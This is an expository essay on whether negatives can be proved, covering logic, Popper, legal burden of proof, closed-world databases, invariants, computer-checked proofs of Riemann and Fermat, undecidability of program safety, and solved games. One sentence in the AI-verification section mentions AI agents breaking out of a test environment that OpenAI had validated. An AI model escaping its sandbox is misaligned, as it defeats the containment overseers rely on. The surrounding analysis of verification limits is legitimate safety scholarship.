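# Can You Prove a Negative? How Absence Is Proved, from Solved Games to AI Safety

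## What the slogan says and when it is a confusion

People who say "you cannot prove a negative" usually mean that you can show that a thing exists or that an event happened, but not that the thing doesn't exist or that the event didn't happen. The saying comes up in arguments about God, Bigfoot and flying saucers, in court, and in disputes over whether a new food or machine is safe. Most of the claims at stake are negative existential claims, that is, claims that nothing of some kind exists: no monster in the lake, no side effect, no input that crashes the program.

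As a general rule the saying is false. Mathematicians prove that no number of a certain kind exists, and programmers prove that a program never reaches a certain error. Yet engineers who test a large AI system and find nothing wrong have not proved that it will never misbehave, a limit that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had in mind for ordinary programs when he remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. Whether the saying is a confusion or a fair description of a limit depends on what the speaker means by it, and speakers mean at least four things:

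- Nobody can prove a sentence with a "not" in it.
- Nobody can show that something does not exist.
- Nobody can establish by observation a claim about every case, when the range of cases is open.
- Whoever denies a claim owes no proof of the denial.

### Sentences with a "not" in them

The philosopher Steven Hales argued against the saying in a four-page essay, *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005). When the Skeptics Society reprinted it in a 2007 newsletter, Hales named some sceptics who accept the saying in a new opening. Richard Dawkins had written that "we can never absolutely prove the non-existence of anything", and Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had conceded the point on television.

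Hales starts from the law of non-contradiction, which is that no proposition is both true and not true. This is a negative, and logicians derive it from no premises. Hales omits the derivation, which is short. If some proposition P were both true and not true, then P and not-P would both follow. That is a contradiction, so no proposition can be both. This proved negative is a counterexample to "Nobody can prove any negative." That claim is universal, meaning that it covers every case, so a single case where it fails makes it false.

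He then applies the saying to itself. "You can't prove a negative" is a negative, so if somebody proved it, it would be false. This argument is slightly weaker than it looks, because it shows only that nobody could prove the saying, and a sentence may be true without having a proof. The law of non-contradiction does refute the saying.

Hales's most general argument uses double negation. Any proposition P is logically equivalent to not-not-P, so a person who can prove that she exists can add one line and prove that she is not nonexistent. If no negative could be proved, then nothing could be proved. (Some mathematicians, the intuitionists, reject the move from not-not-P to P, but they accept the move from P to not-not-P, which is the one Hales needs.) More natural claims can also be reworded. "No input crashes this program" means the same as "every input leaves it running", so it would be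 strange if one were harder to prove than the other.

American judges have made a different mistake about the word "negative", which the political scientist Anthony Fowler described in Good Authority's *Chief Justice Roberts and other judges have a hard time with statistics* (2017). Arizona gave publicly funded candidates extra money to match private contributions, and opponents told the Supreme Court that this had a negative effect on private political speech. A team of political scientists looked for such an effect and found no evidence of one. Chief Justice John Roberts set their findings aside, remarking that "it is never easy to prove a negative". Fowler and two colleagues call this the negative effect fallacy. A negative effect is a number with a minus sign, and statisticians detect a fall with the same tests they use to detect a rise. A researcher can measure a fall in speech, even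 though it consists of things people did not say, by comparing how much people spoke with the scheme and without it. Fowler and his colleagues traced the mistake back to 1960 and found it in cases on criminal law, voting rights and campaign finance.

### Things that do not exist

Someone might grant all of this and still hold that existence is special, because logic can handle the word "not" but nobody can show that a thing does not exist anywhere.

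Some negatives can be proved with simple arithmetic. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives the example that all numbers between 10 and 20 are divisible except 11, 13, 17 and 19, which means there are no other primes in that range. Anyone can check this by finding a divisor for each of the five remaining numbers (12, 14, 15, 16 and 18). Similarly, a person can learn that there is no milk in a small, well-lit refrigerator by looking inside.

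Hales offers a harder case, a proof that there have never been unicorns:

1. Had there ever been unicorns, fossil hunters would have found traces of them.
2. Fossil hunters have found no such traces.
3. So there have never been any unicorns.

The argument has a valid form, *modus tollens*: if A then B; not B; so not A. The obvious objection is that Hales asserts the two premises without proving them. He replies that demanding proof of every premise leads to an infinite regress, since each new proof has premises of its own, and that this would make positive conclusions as unprovable as negative ones.

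That is fair, but he doesn't examine the premises closely enough. The second is itself a negative existential claim, about fossils instead of animals. Replacing one negative with the other helps only because palaeontologists have catalogued their finds, whereas nobody has a catalogue of every animal that ever lived. The first premise amounts to the claim that the fossil catalogue would include unicorns if any had existed. That claim needs support, because many real species left no fossil that anyone has found. Nearly every practical proof of absence has a premise of this type.

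Hales also considers a weaker claim that defenders of the saying often fall back on, which is that perhaps they mean only that a search never gives certainty. If investigators search the world for Bigfoot and find nothing, a believer can answer that Bigfoot is shy and may be in the next stand of trees. Hales agrees that the search leaves room for doubt, but denies that this has anything to do with negatives. The argument from the search is inductive, meaning that it reasons from observed cases to unobserved ones, and no inductive argument gives certainty. Europeans had seen only white swans and believed that all swans were white until they found black ones in Australia. Bertrand Russell's chicken expects the farmer to bring food because he always has, but one day the farmer comes to kill it. We still rely on induction, as when we turn on the kitchen tap and expect water. Hales concludes that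 negatives are no harder to prove than anything else.

Hales is right about certainty. But "all swans are white" is an odd example of a positive claim, since it is equivalent to "there is no swan that is not white". His other examples, tomorrow's sunrise and the chicken's dinner, also go beyond what anyone has observed. By contrast, one good look at a black swan establishes that at least one exists, as firmly as observation can establish anything. Negative and positive claims are therefore on a par, as Hales argues, when both go beyond the evidence, but claims that need only one case still differ from claims that need all of them.

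### Claims about every case

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on that difference. He argued that no number of particular observations entails a universal law, but a single contrary observation is enough to deduce that the law is false.

Popper also noticed that laws of nature can be stated as negatives. The conservation of energy, for example, comes to "there is no perpetual motion machine". He compared such laws to prohibitions, because each forbids something and a single instance of the forbidden thing refutes it. Verifying the law would mean checking that the forbidden thing is absent everywhere and at every time, and "we cannot search the whole world". A bare claim of existence can't be refuted for the same reason. If someone holds that white ravens exist somewhere, at some time, no failed search contradicts him. Popper says outright that the logic is symmetrical,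 since observation can only refute a universal claim and can only verify a bare existence claim.

Refutation is less final in practice than in theory. A person can save a favourite law by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, adjusting a definition, or refusing to believe the observation. Popper admits this, and answers that scientists should adopt rules of method that forbid such escapes. An engineer meets the same problem when a user reports a crash and the developer blames the user's hardware, because somebody still has to establish that the counterexample is real.

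Popper's chemistry example shows that a search need not be blind and endless. Chemists had looked in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. The claim that such an element exists gave them very little to test. With a theory of what the element would be like, they knew what to look for, and a failed search could count as some evidence that it didn't exist.

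Tom Standage, an editor at *The Economist*, applies the asymmetry to technology in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* (2011). He complains that people constantly demand proof that some technology does no harm. A single injury shows that a technology is dangerous, but if researchers look for harm in every way they can think of and find none, the question is still open, because "lack of evidence of harm" covers both "safe as far as we can tell" and "we still can't be sure".

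American food regulators work on the same basis. According to eCFR's *Part 170—Food Additives*, a chapter of the US federal regulations, scientists cannot at present show beyond all doubt that any substance is absolutely harmless. "Safe" therefore means that competent scientists are reasonably certain that the substance does no harm under the conditions of its intended use. They have to consider how much of it people will probably eat, how it adds to related substances in the diet, and what safety margins experts think appropriate. This is a weaker claim than absolute harmlessness because it requires only reasonable certainty and covers only the intended use, which would exclude eating large amounts of a preservative on its own.

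Standage is right about technologies in general, and this is the strongest form of the saying, but he overreaches in two places. First, he repeats the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, although a careful search that finds nothing does make harm less likely, by an amount that can be calculated with probability theory. Second, "definitely safe" is impossible to prove because "harm" covers every user, dose, combination and decade, but a proof may be possible for one named harm under a limited set of conditions. Engineers can prove that a pocket calculator's adding circuit, at least as designed, never returns a wrong sum, even though nobody can prove that the calculator will never hurt anyone.

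### Who owes the proof

In arguments about ghosts or gods, a sceptic who says "you can't prove a negative" often means that the believer should bring evidence, and that nobody has to disprove a claim nobody has supported. Lawyers have an old rule to the same effect. The Roman jurist Paulus wrote *Ei incumbit probatio qui dicit, non qui negat* (*Digest* XXII, 3, 2), which means that the party who asserts a fact has to prove it, and the party who denies it does not have to disprove it.

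This is a rule about fairness, and it has no bearing on what anyone can prove. Criminal courts convict more defendants than they acquit, so a presumption based on the odds would be one of guilt. Courts presume innocence because they think it worse to condemn someone on suspicion than to let a guilty person go. An acquittal means that the prosecution failed to prove its case. Concluding from the acquittal alone that the defendant did not do it is an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating an unproved claim as a false one. Lawyers also thought that negatives could be proved. The bibliography of *Requiem for the Burden of the Proof* lists a treatise printed in Venice in 1584 titled *Negativa qualiter probanda*, "how a negative is to be proved".

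The law sometimes requires a party to prove something it cannot prove. Lawyers call this a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, because a lack of evidence cannot show that the devil does not exist, even though evidence might show that he does. In the standard example, an inventor holds a patent on a process for making an article, and a rival starts selling the same article. To win in court, the inventor would have to prove that the rival used the patented process, but he cannot see into the rival's factory. A court can address this by presuming that the rival used the patented process unless it shows that it used another, or by letting the inventor inspect the rival's documents.

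The devil's proof is a problem of access to evidence. The inventor is trying to prove a positive claim, that a rival used his process, and he cannot because the evidence is in the rival's factory. Both remedies work because the rival knows what happens there.

One therefore cannot assign the burden of proof by looking for the word "not". A company that tells the public "our product is safe" has affirmed something, so by Paulus's rule it must prove it, even though the claim means that no harm will come. If its critics say "the product is dangerous", they must prove their claim too.

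### The domain decides

The readings about wording and existence go wrong in the same place, and a little notation makes it visible. Let P be the claim that something has a certain property, which logicians write ∃x P(x): there is an x such that P(x). Its denial, not-P, then turns into

∀x ¬P(x)

or "for all x, not P(x)". The "not" has moved inside, where it does no harm, since checking that one given thing lacks a property is usually as easy as checking that it has it. What remains is "for all x", and the question is: all x of what?

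A claim's domain is the set of cases it covers. A domain is closed when somebody knows its full extent, either from a complete list or from a rule that generates every case. If the list is a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the claim splits into n smaller ones, ¬P(a₁), ¬P(a₂), …, ¬P(aₙ), and a person or a computer can check each of them if n is not too large. A rule can generate infinitely many cases. The whole numbers, for example, are a closed domain because starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1 generates them all. An argument can cover every whole number even though nobody can inspect each one. In an open domain, we have neither a list nor a rule, so we can only keep looking.

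An airline clerk can prove that "no passenger named Smith is on this flight" by reading the complete manifest of 180 names and finding no Smith. The sentence "no one named Smith has ever been in this city" has the same grammar and logical form, but it can't be proved this way, because nobody has kept a list of everyone who has ever passed through the city, and no rule generates one. One signature in an old hotel register would refute the claim, but no number of registers without a Smith would establish it. Both claims can be reworded as positive sentences, such as "every passenger on this flight has some name other than Smith", but this makes neither of them easier or harder to prove.

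### How anyone knows that the list is complete

The clerk's proof depends on the word "complete". The computer scientist Reiter (1977) worked out what that word implies in *On Closed World Data Bases*, also using an airline example. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, any user will conclude that the flight does not connect them. That conclusion does not follow from the records by ordinary logic. Reiter shows this with four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four recorded facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, a human reader answers c and d. A program that accepts only what follows from the records returns nobody, because no record rules out that c or d teaches B.

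One repair is to record the missing negatives. With twelve possible pairs of teacher and student, that means eight more entries, and in a database of realistic size the negatives would far outnumber everything else. Reiter's alternative is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that does not follow from the database as false. This gives the answer everybody expected but, as he stresses, it presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the school does not know whether a teaches C, it cannot use the assumption, because the gap in its records would be treated as a definite "no".

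The assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose an airline's only record is that Ann or Bob is aboard. It does not follow from this that Ann is aboard, and it does not follow that Bob is. Under the assumption, then, neither is aboard, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in consistent databases built from Horn clauses, a restricted form of statement that cannot express such an either-or.

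In a later paper, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) distinguished another assumption that the clerk needs. He called it domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. A stowaway breaks this assumption. If a passenger's entry omits half of her double-barrelled surname, the closed-world assumption fails instead, because she is on the list but that fact about her is missing.

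Whether a list is complete depends on how people made it. *The Closed World Assumption*, a University of Texas logic textbook, contrasts a registrar's records with a list of Facebook friends. The records include every course that every student has taken, so if they show no English course for a student, that student took none. Chris's list of Facebook friends doesn't include everyone she knows, so she may know someone who isn't on it. Some searches have no list behind them. The textbook's example is the albino peacock, which exists even though someone could look for quite a while without finding one. Many databases are complete in some parts and full of gaps in others, and researchers have devised formal languages for stating which parts are complete.

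So "the manifest is complete" is a separate claim that needs its own support. It is another negative existential claim, since it means that nobody boarded without an entry. But it covers only one door for forty minutes, and the airline can have staff scan every pass at that door and count heads before take-off to check that the numbers agree. This is Hales's regress of premises again, and it stops, as he said it must, at something people are prepared to accept without further proof. They have better reason to accept the scans and the headcount in this way than a claim about everyone who ever visited a city.

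Programmers who want to prove an absence have to make the same preparations. They need a specification, an exact statement of what the system must do or must never do, because "it never goes wrong" is no more checkable than "no suspicious person is on this flight". They also need a system model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The proof is about this model, so if the real machine can do something the model omits, the proof doesn't cover it.

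An AI chatbot's possible inputs are easier to specify than its misbehaviour. Suppose the chatbot accepts up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts, far too many to try, but they form a closed domain because a simple rule generates every one. There is no agreed specification of misbehaviour, and much of what people would count as misbehaviour depends on events outside the computer. The same answer about chemistry may help a student or a poisoner, and the list of prompts does not record which of them is asking.

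## Proof by an argument that covers every case at once

The airline clerk could read all 180 names, but nobody can read 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts or check every whole number. Proving an absence among that many cases requires finding a property they all share and reasoning from it.

### A chessboard and a counter

A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two squares that share an edge. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares leaves 62. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

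An intact board has 12,988,816 domino tilings, so someone experimenting with the sawn board would have a great many arrangements to try, and after a week of failures might still suspect they had missed one that worked. But counting the colours shows that no arrangement works. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the sawn board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Squares that share an edge have different colours, so every domino covers one of each. A tiling by 31 dominoes would therefore need 31 squares of each colour, which the sawn board doesn't have.

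This is a proof by contradiction. The prover assumes that the thing exists, derives something impossible and concludes that it does not exist. The argument does not depend on how the dominoes are arranged or on the board being 8 by 8. On any board with an even side n, removing two opposite corners leaves n²/2 squares of one colour and n²/2 − 2 of the other, so the same argument rules out a tiling on infinitely many boards.

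The argument works in only one direction, because equal numbers of each colour don't guarantee a tiling. Removing the two squares next to a corner, and two squares of the other colour far away, leaves 30 of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner square because both its neighbours are gone.

In the second example, a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 or 6 each time somebody presses a button. After n presses there are 2ⁿ possible histories, and n has no limit. The counter can never show 7, because it starts on an even number, adding 2 or 6 to an even number gives another even number, and 7 is odd.

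Evenness is what mathematicians and programmers call an invariant, a property that meets three conditions:

1. It holds at the start.
2. It survives every step: if it holds before a step, it holds after it.
3. It excludes the bad outcome.

These conditions are enough, by mathematical induction. Suppose a property met the first two conditions but failed at some moment. Then there would be a first moment at which it failed. That moment can't be the start, by condition 1, so some step led to it from a moment at which the property held. But by condition 2 the property still holds after that step, which is a contradiction. The property therefore holds at every moment, and by condition 3 the bad outcome never happens. Checking two facts about addition is thus enough to rule out the bad outcome in infinitely many histories.

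The hard part is finding the invariant, which here must be stronger than the claim we want to prove. "The counter does not show 7" is true at every moment and meets conditions 1 and 3, but it fails condition 2, because one more press could take a counter showing 5 to 7. The counter never shows 5 either, but that also needs a proof. Evenness rules out 5, 7 and every other odd number, and every press preserves it.

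### Checking many cases

Without an argument of this kind, a person can only check cases, and a pattern can hold for a great many cases before it breaks. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya drew attention to a pattern in the way numbers split into primes. The number 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 has three prime factors, an odd number, and 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 has four, an even number. If someone counts upwards and tallies the two kinds, then from 2 onwards the odd kind stays level or ahead until 906,150,257, where it first falls behind. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the pattern must break somewhere, and he put the break at a number of 362 digits, far too large to reach by counting. Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest failure only in 1980.

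A worse example is the logarithmic integral li(x), a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to x. For every x that anyone has tried, the estimate is slightly too high. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²*, cite a calculation that confirms this from 2 up to 10¹⁹, as well as J. E. Littlewood's 1914 proof that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often.

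Platt and Trudgian tested the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unproved claim in mathematics. The Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, equals zero at infinitely many points in a certain vertical strip of the complex plane. The hypothesis is that all of these points lie on the strip's centre line or, put negatively, that none lies off it. Platt and Trudgian confirmed this for the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros, using 7.5 million core hours, or more than 850 years of work for a single processor core.

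Within its range, this calculation was a proof. An adjusted version of the function changes sign along the centre line, and each change of sign marks a zero. Alan Turing's method gives the total number of zeros in the strip up to a given height. If the count on the line equals that total, there are no zeros elsewhere in the strip up to that height. Platt and Trudgian also kept track of every rounding error. It is not clear that two calculations from 2004, which stopped at lower heights, did the same. None of this work settled whether the infinitely many zeros higher up are also on the line.

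On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof for all of them. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found it working with Claude, the company's AI model. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a paper in English. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write out every step of an argument precisely enough for a computer to check. Such a file is a certificate, a record that lets a simple, independent program confirm a result without repeating the search for it.

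The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that they first checked that Alpöge had proved the right statement by comparing his theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Then they ran the proof through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers also come with a mathematical guarantee, assuming the axioms of set theory, that they will not accept a false proof.

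A week before Alpöge's release, another project had finished a Lean proof that the hypothesis holds up to a height of 10⁸, a small fraction of the range that Platt and Trudgian covered. According to the project's announcement, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the library ran to 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and took over 240,000 CPU hours to build on a supercomputer. The proof for every height is shorter than this one because a general argument doesn't get longer with each zero it covers, as a proof that goes through the zeros does.

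### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. This is as pure a negative as mathematics offers. People could try numbers for centuries without finding a solution, but that was weak evidence. Leonhard Euler had made a similar claim, that nobody could write an nth power as a sum of fewer than n positive nth powers, and it fell in 1966 to one line of arithmetic:

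27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's claim by contradiction. If there were a solution, mathematicians could use its three numbers to construct a particular elliptic curve (a curve with a certain kind of cubic equation). Kenneth Ribet had already proved that this curve could not be "modular", a property that ties elliptic curves to highly symmetrical functions. Wiles proved that every curve in a family that would include this one is modular. The curve therefore can't exist, and neither can the solution, so nobody has to try any values of a, b or c.

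It took people a long time to be sure of this argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that Wiles presented a proof in June 1993 and that a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months into the checking. Wiles spent a year repairing it, eventually with his former student Richard Taylor. The proof he published in 1995 was 129 pages long. Earlier, when a large prize was offered in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year.

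In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. It has 13 million lines of Lean, includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so the mathematics was not new. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a human effort to check a proof by a more modern route. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he congratulated the company and said this was the last theorem outstanding on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for proof checkers.

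### Claims that one case settles

One equation disproved Euler's claim, while proving Fermat's took 358 years and required a new branch of number theory. Logicians can describe this difference exactly. They start with a check R(a, w) that a program can always complete in finite time, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer.

- A **Sigma-1 claim** has the form ∃w R(a, w): some candidate passes the check.
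- A **Pi-1 claim** has the form ∀w R(a, w): every candidate passes it.

"Some fifth power is the sum of four smaller ones" is a Sigma-1 claim. Anyone who doubts it can check the five numbers, called a witness, with a calculator. Fermat's Last Theorem is a Pi-1 claim, where R is the check that particular values of a, b, c and n do not satisfy the equation. The denial of a Sigma-1 claim is always a Pi-1 claim, and vice versa. This is Popper's asymmetry between finding a white raven and ruling one out, except that the cases are numbers and a rule generates all of them.

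Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, place the safety of programs in this scheme. Fix a specification that forbids some event, such as deleting the user's files. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken the rule. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps and watching. The claim that P is safe is then

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

or "for every input and every number of steps, no violation". This is a Pi-1 claim. "P is unsafe" is a Sigma-1 claim, and an attacker who finds one input that breaks the rule has settled it. A thousand clean test runs settle only a thousand instances, which was Dijkstra's point about testing.

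The domain is infinite but closed, since a rule generates every pair of input and step count. People have proved claims about such domains, as with the counter and Fermat's equation. Could one method prove such claims for every program?

### No program sorts all the others

In 1936 Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. The usual modern version says that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Then it would be easy to write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite. If H reports "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", D halts. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have reported "halts", so D loops.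 If D loops, H must have reported "runs forever", so D halts. Both are impossible, so H cannot exist.

Turing's theorem proves a negative about every program that anyone will ever write. A similar negative holds for safety. Suppose Q is a program that deletes the user's files. For any other program M, we can build a new program that first runs M inside a harmless simulation and then, if M finishes, runs Q. The new program deletes the files if M halts and never reaches Q if M runs forever, so it is safe exactly when M runs forever. Anyone who could correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe could therefore solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nobody can solve it, so nobody can sort all programs this way either. Logicians call this kind of argument a reduction, and they call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

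The reduction has two requirements, which Kang and Kim state. There must be at least one unsafe program to play the part of Q, and the simulation must neither break the rule itself nor prevent Q from breaking it afterwards. Both hold for nearly any rule worth enforcing. (The theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, though usually far too many for anyone to check one by one.)

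### A better guesser does not help

Modern AI systems find software flaws and mathematical proofs by guessing candidates and checking each one. If such a system searches a program and finds no exploits, that doesn't guarantee there are none, even if the system was trained on every known exploit.

Kang and Kim prove a limit on what an automated search can rule out. They wrote after AI agents broke out of a test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. Their theorem covers any combination of a guesser and a rule for when to give up, provided a computer can run both. The system tries the guesser's candidates in order, reports "found" at the first success, and reports "none found" if it reaches its limit. A report of "found" is always correct, because the system has checked the candidate. But if the underlying question is undecidable, as safety is, "none found" is wrong for infinitely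 many programs.

If "none found" were wrong for only finitely many programs, a new system could check a table of those programs first and be right about every program. Undecidability rules that out. The argument assumes only that the guesser is computable and always produces a next candidate, so it applies equally to a system that tries inputs in alphabetical order and to the best AI model anyone will ever train. Removing the limit doesn't help, because a guesser that eventually tries every input finds every flaw that exists but runs forever on a safe program.

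The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that errors are frequent. There can be infinitely many errors even if they are rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only one in a thousand of the first million numbers is a square. Kang and Kim's result gives no error rate and identifies no program of practical interest on which a search would fail. As they say, a better guesser finds more of the flaws within a given budget, so when it finds none, that can be better evidence that none exist, though it is never proof.

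### What undecidability leaves open

Some programs can be proved safe, although people sometimes conclude from Turing's theorem that none can. The theorem is that for every sorting procedure there is some program that it fails to sort correctly. It does not follow that every procedure fails on the same program, much less that every procedure fails on every program. The counter, for example, is easily written as a program, and evenness proves that it never shows 7.

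The same holds for much larger programs. As Kang and Kim point out, each of the three conditions on an invariant concerns a single state or a single step, so a programmer can establish them from the code without following any run. Unlike Turing's imagined sorter, the programmer can also choose what program to write. A verification tool that may return "don't know" can be right every time it returns "safe", and the programmer can rewrite any code that gets a "don't know" until the tool finds a proof. Many compilers already treat ordinary type errors this way, so they reject some harmless programs. Kang and Kim recommend that engineers build a system containing an AI agent so that they can prove it safe, and that they do so before anyone deploys it. They add that even then the risk moves elsewhere, for example into the specification.

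AI guessers help with this part of the work. "Program P has a proof of safety" is a Sigma-1 claim, even though "program P is safe" is not, so a single proof is enough to establish it. An unreliable guesser does no harm, because a checker rejects the bad candidates. Similarly, some early attempts in Claude's work on Fermat's theorem failed, but those failures don't count against the finished proof.

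### True claims without a proof

Another limit is that a safe program may have no proof of its safety in a fixed theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules, chosen in advance, whose proofs a program can check. This follows from a discovery Kurt Gödel made in the 1930s, and it applies to any such theory that is consistent and contains basic arithmetic.

Such a theory never proves an unsafe program safe. If a program is unsafe, some finite run breaks the rule, and a step-by-step record of that run gives a proof in the theory that the program is unsafe. If the theory also proved the program safe, it would contradict itself. Suppose that every safe program had a proof of safety in the theory. Then we could decide whether any given program is safe by searching for a violation and a proof of safety at the same time, because one of the searches would always succeed. Turing's theorem rules out any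 such procedure, so some safe programs have no proof of safety in the theory.

One such program goes through every proof in the theory, looking for a proof that 0 = 1, and deletes the user's files if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the program searches forever and never deletes the files. But proving the program safe would also prove the theory consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. A stronger consistent theory can prove it, but can't prove its own consistency either. So each limit applies to a particular theory, and every true claim can be proved in some theory. The example is also contrived, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that the software in a braking system or a pacemaker resembles it.

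### Complexity and the verification of AI

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit aimed specifically at AI. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there is hardly any shorter way to produce it than to write it out. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must obey as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". He then proves that for any fixed, sound theory and any large enough n, the theory has no proof of the combined statement

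P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x at all. The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. If there were such a proof, a short program could search through the theory's proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print the x it mentions. That program needs little more than the digits of n, so it is much shorter than n. But then x has a short description after all, which contradicts K(x) > n.

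That theorem is sound, but Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity doesn't follow from it. Chaitin's argument shows that the theory cannot prove that x is complex, but certifying compliance doesn't require proving that. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 50, the input is a gigabyte of camera footage from a busy street, and the car's chosen speed is 40. However complex the footage is, the proof of compliance is that 40 is less than 50. The example also meets Hasan's one assumption about policies, which is that for infinitely many lengths, a fixed share of all strings of that length comply.

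Whenever a program can calculate whether a case complies, writing out the calculation gives a proof, so every compliant case has a proof, however complex the case is. If no program can calculate this, some compliant cases may have no proof. Turing and Gödel had already shown that, and it doesn't depend on how complex the case is.

Hasan's remedy has the same problem. He proposes that an AI system attach to each output its own proof of compliance. But he has already defined a verifier as a program that checks supplied proofs, so if a compliant case had no proof in the theory, the system would have nothing to attach. Requiring a certificate with every output may still be good engineering, but each certificate covers only one input and one output. Even a long run of certificates would therefore leave the Pi-1 claim, that the system never breaks the policy, as open as a long run of passed tests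 does.

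## Proof by checking every case: solved games and exhaustive searches

Passing a set of tests proves a universal claim if the tests cover every case. The number of cases must be finite, and it is usually far too large to check unless somebody finds a way to skip most of the work. Games show how this is done, because their rules generate every position and leave no doubt about who has won.

### A pile of eight counters

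Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 counters from a pile of 8, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Does the first player have a winning strategy, that is, a way to win whatever the opponent does?

The game can go in 81 different ways, few enough to list, but working backwards is quicker. A player who faces an empty pile has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. (*Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) notes that a position without moves is a loss in every game that the last player able to move wins.) Any other pile is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent a losing pile, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent a winning one.

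| Counters left | Player to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | loses | the opponent took the last counter |
| 1, 2 or 3 | wins | can take everything |
| 4 | loses | every move leaves 1, 2 or 3 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | wins | can leave 4 |
| 8 | loses | every move leaves 5, 6 or 7 |

So the first player has no winning strategy. Checking nine pile sizes is enough to cover 81 games because many games reach the same pile size, and what can happen next depends only on that size.

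The table also gives the second player a strategy: reply so that the two moves add up to 4. This keeps the pile a multiple of 4 after each reply, which is an invariant. Someone who knows the strategy can check it by playing through 9 games instead of 81, because the check has to cover all three of the first player's options on each of two turns, but only one reply to each. This is the main way programs that solve large games reduce their work.

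Researchers call a game strongly solved when they know the result of every position, as in the table. They call it weakly solved when they know the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. Sometimes they know that result but not the strategy. In the board game Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but nobody knows how on large boards.

### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that neither player has a winning strategy, so perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

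They began at the end of the game, as with the pile. Their program worked out the result of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. The finished database covers 39 trillion positions and takes up 237 gigabytes. Computing the part with up to eight pieces took seven years, starting in 1989. Repeating the computation in 2001 took a month.

Extending the database to the full 24 pieces would have taken about 10¹⁸ bytes of storage, even with excellent compression. Instead, the team worked forwards from the starting position until the lines of play reached positions in the database. One program kept the tree of moves and picked out the positions that looked easiest to settle, and others searched those positions. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions. Together, the search and the database covered roughly one in every three or four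 million positions in the game.

So few were enough for the same reason that 9 games were enough with the pile. To prove that Black, who moves first, cannot win, the program must consider every Black move but only one good White reply to each. For example, after the opening move 9–14 (from square 9 to square 14), it searched only the reply 23–18 and showed that Black then gets at most a draw, so White's other replies didn't need to be checked. To prove that White cannot win either, the program chose one good opening move for Black, 9–13, and examined all seven of White's replies. If players have b moves to choose from at each turn and a game lasts d turns, there are about bᵈ possible games, but in the best case a search needs to look at only about the square root of that number. The rules of checkers also helped, because a player who can capture must do so, which quickly brings the game down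 to ten pieces.

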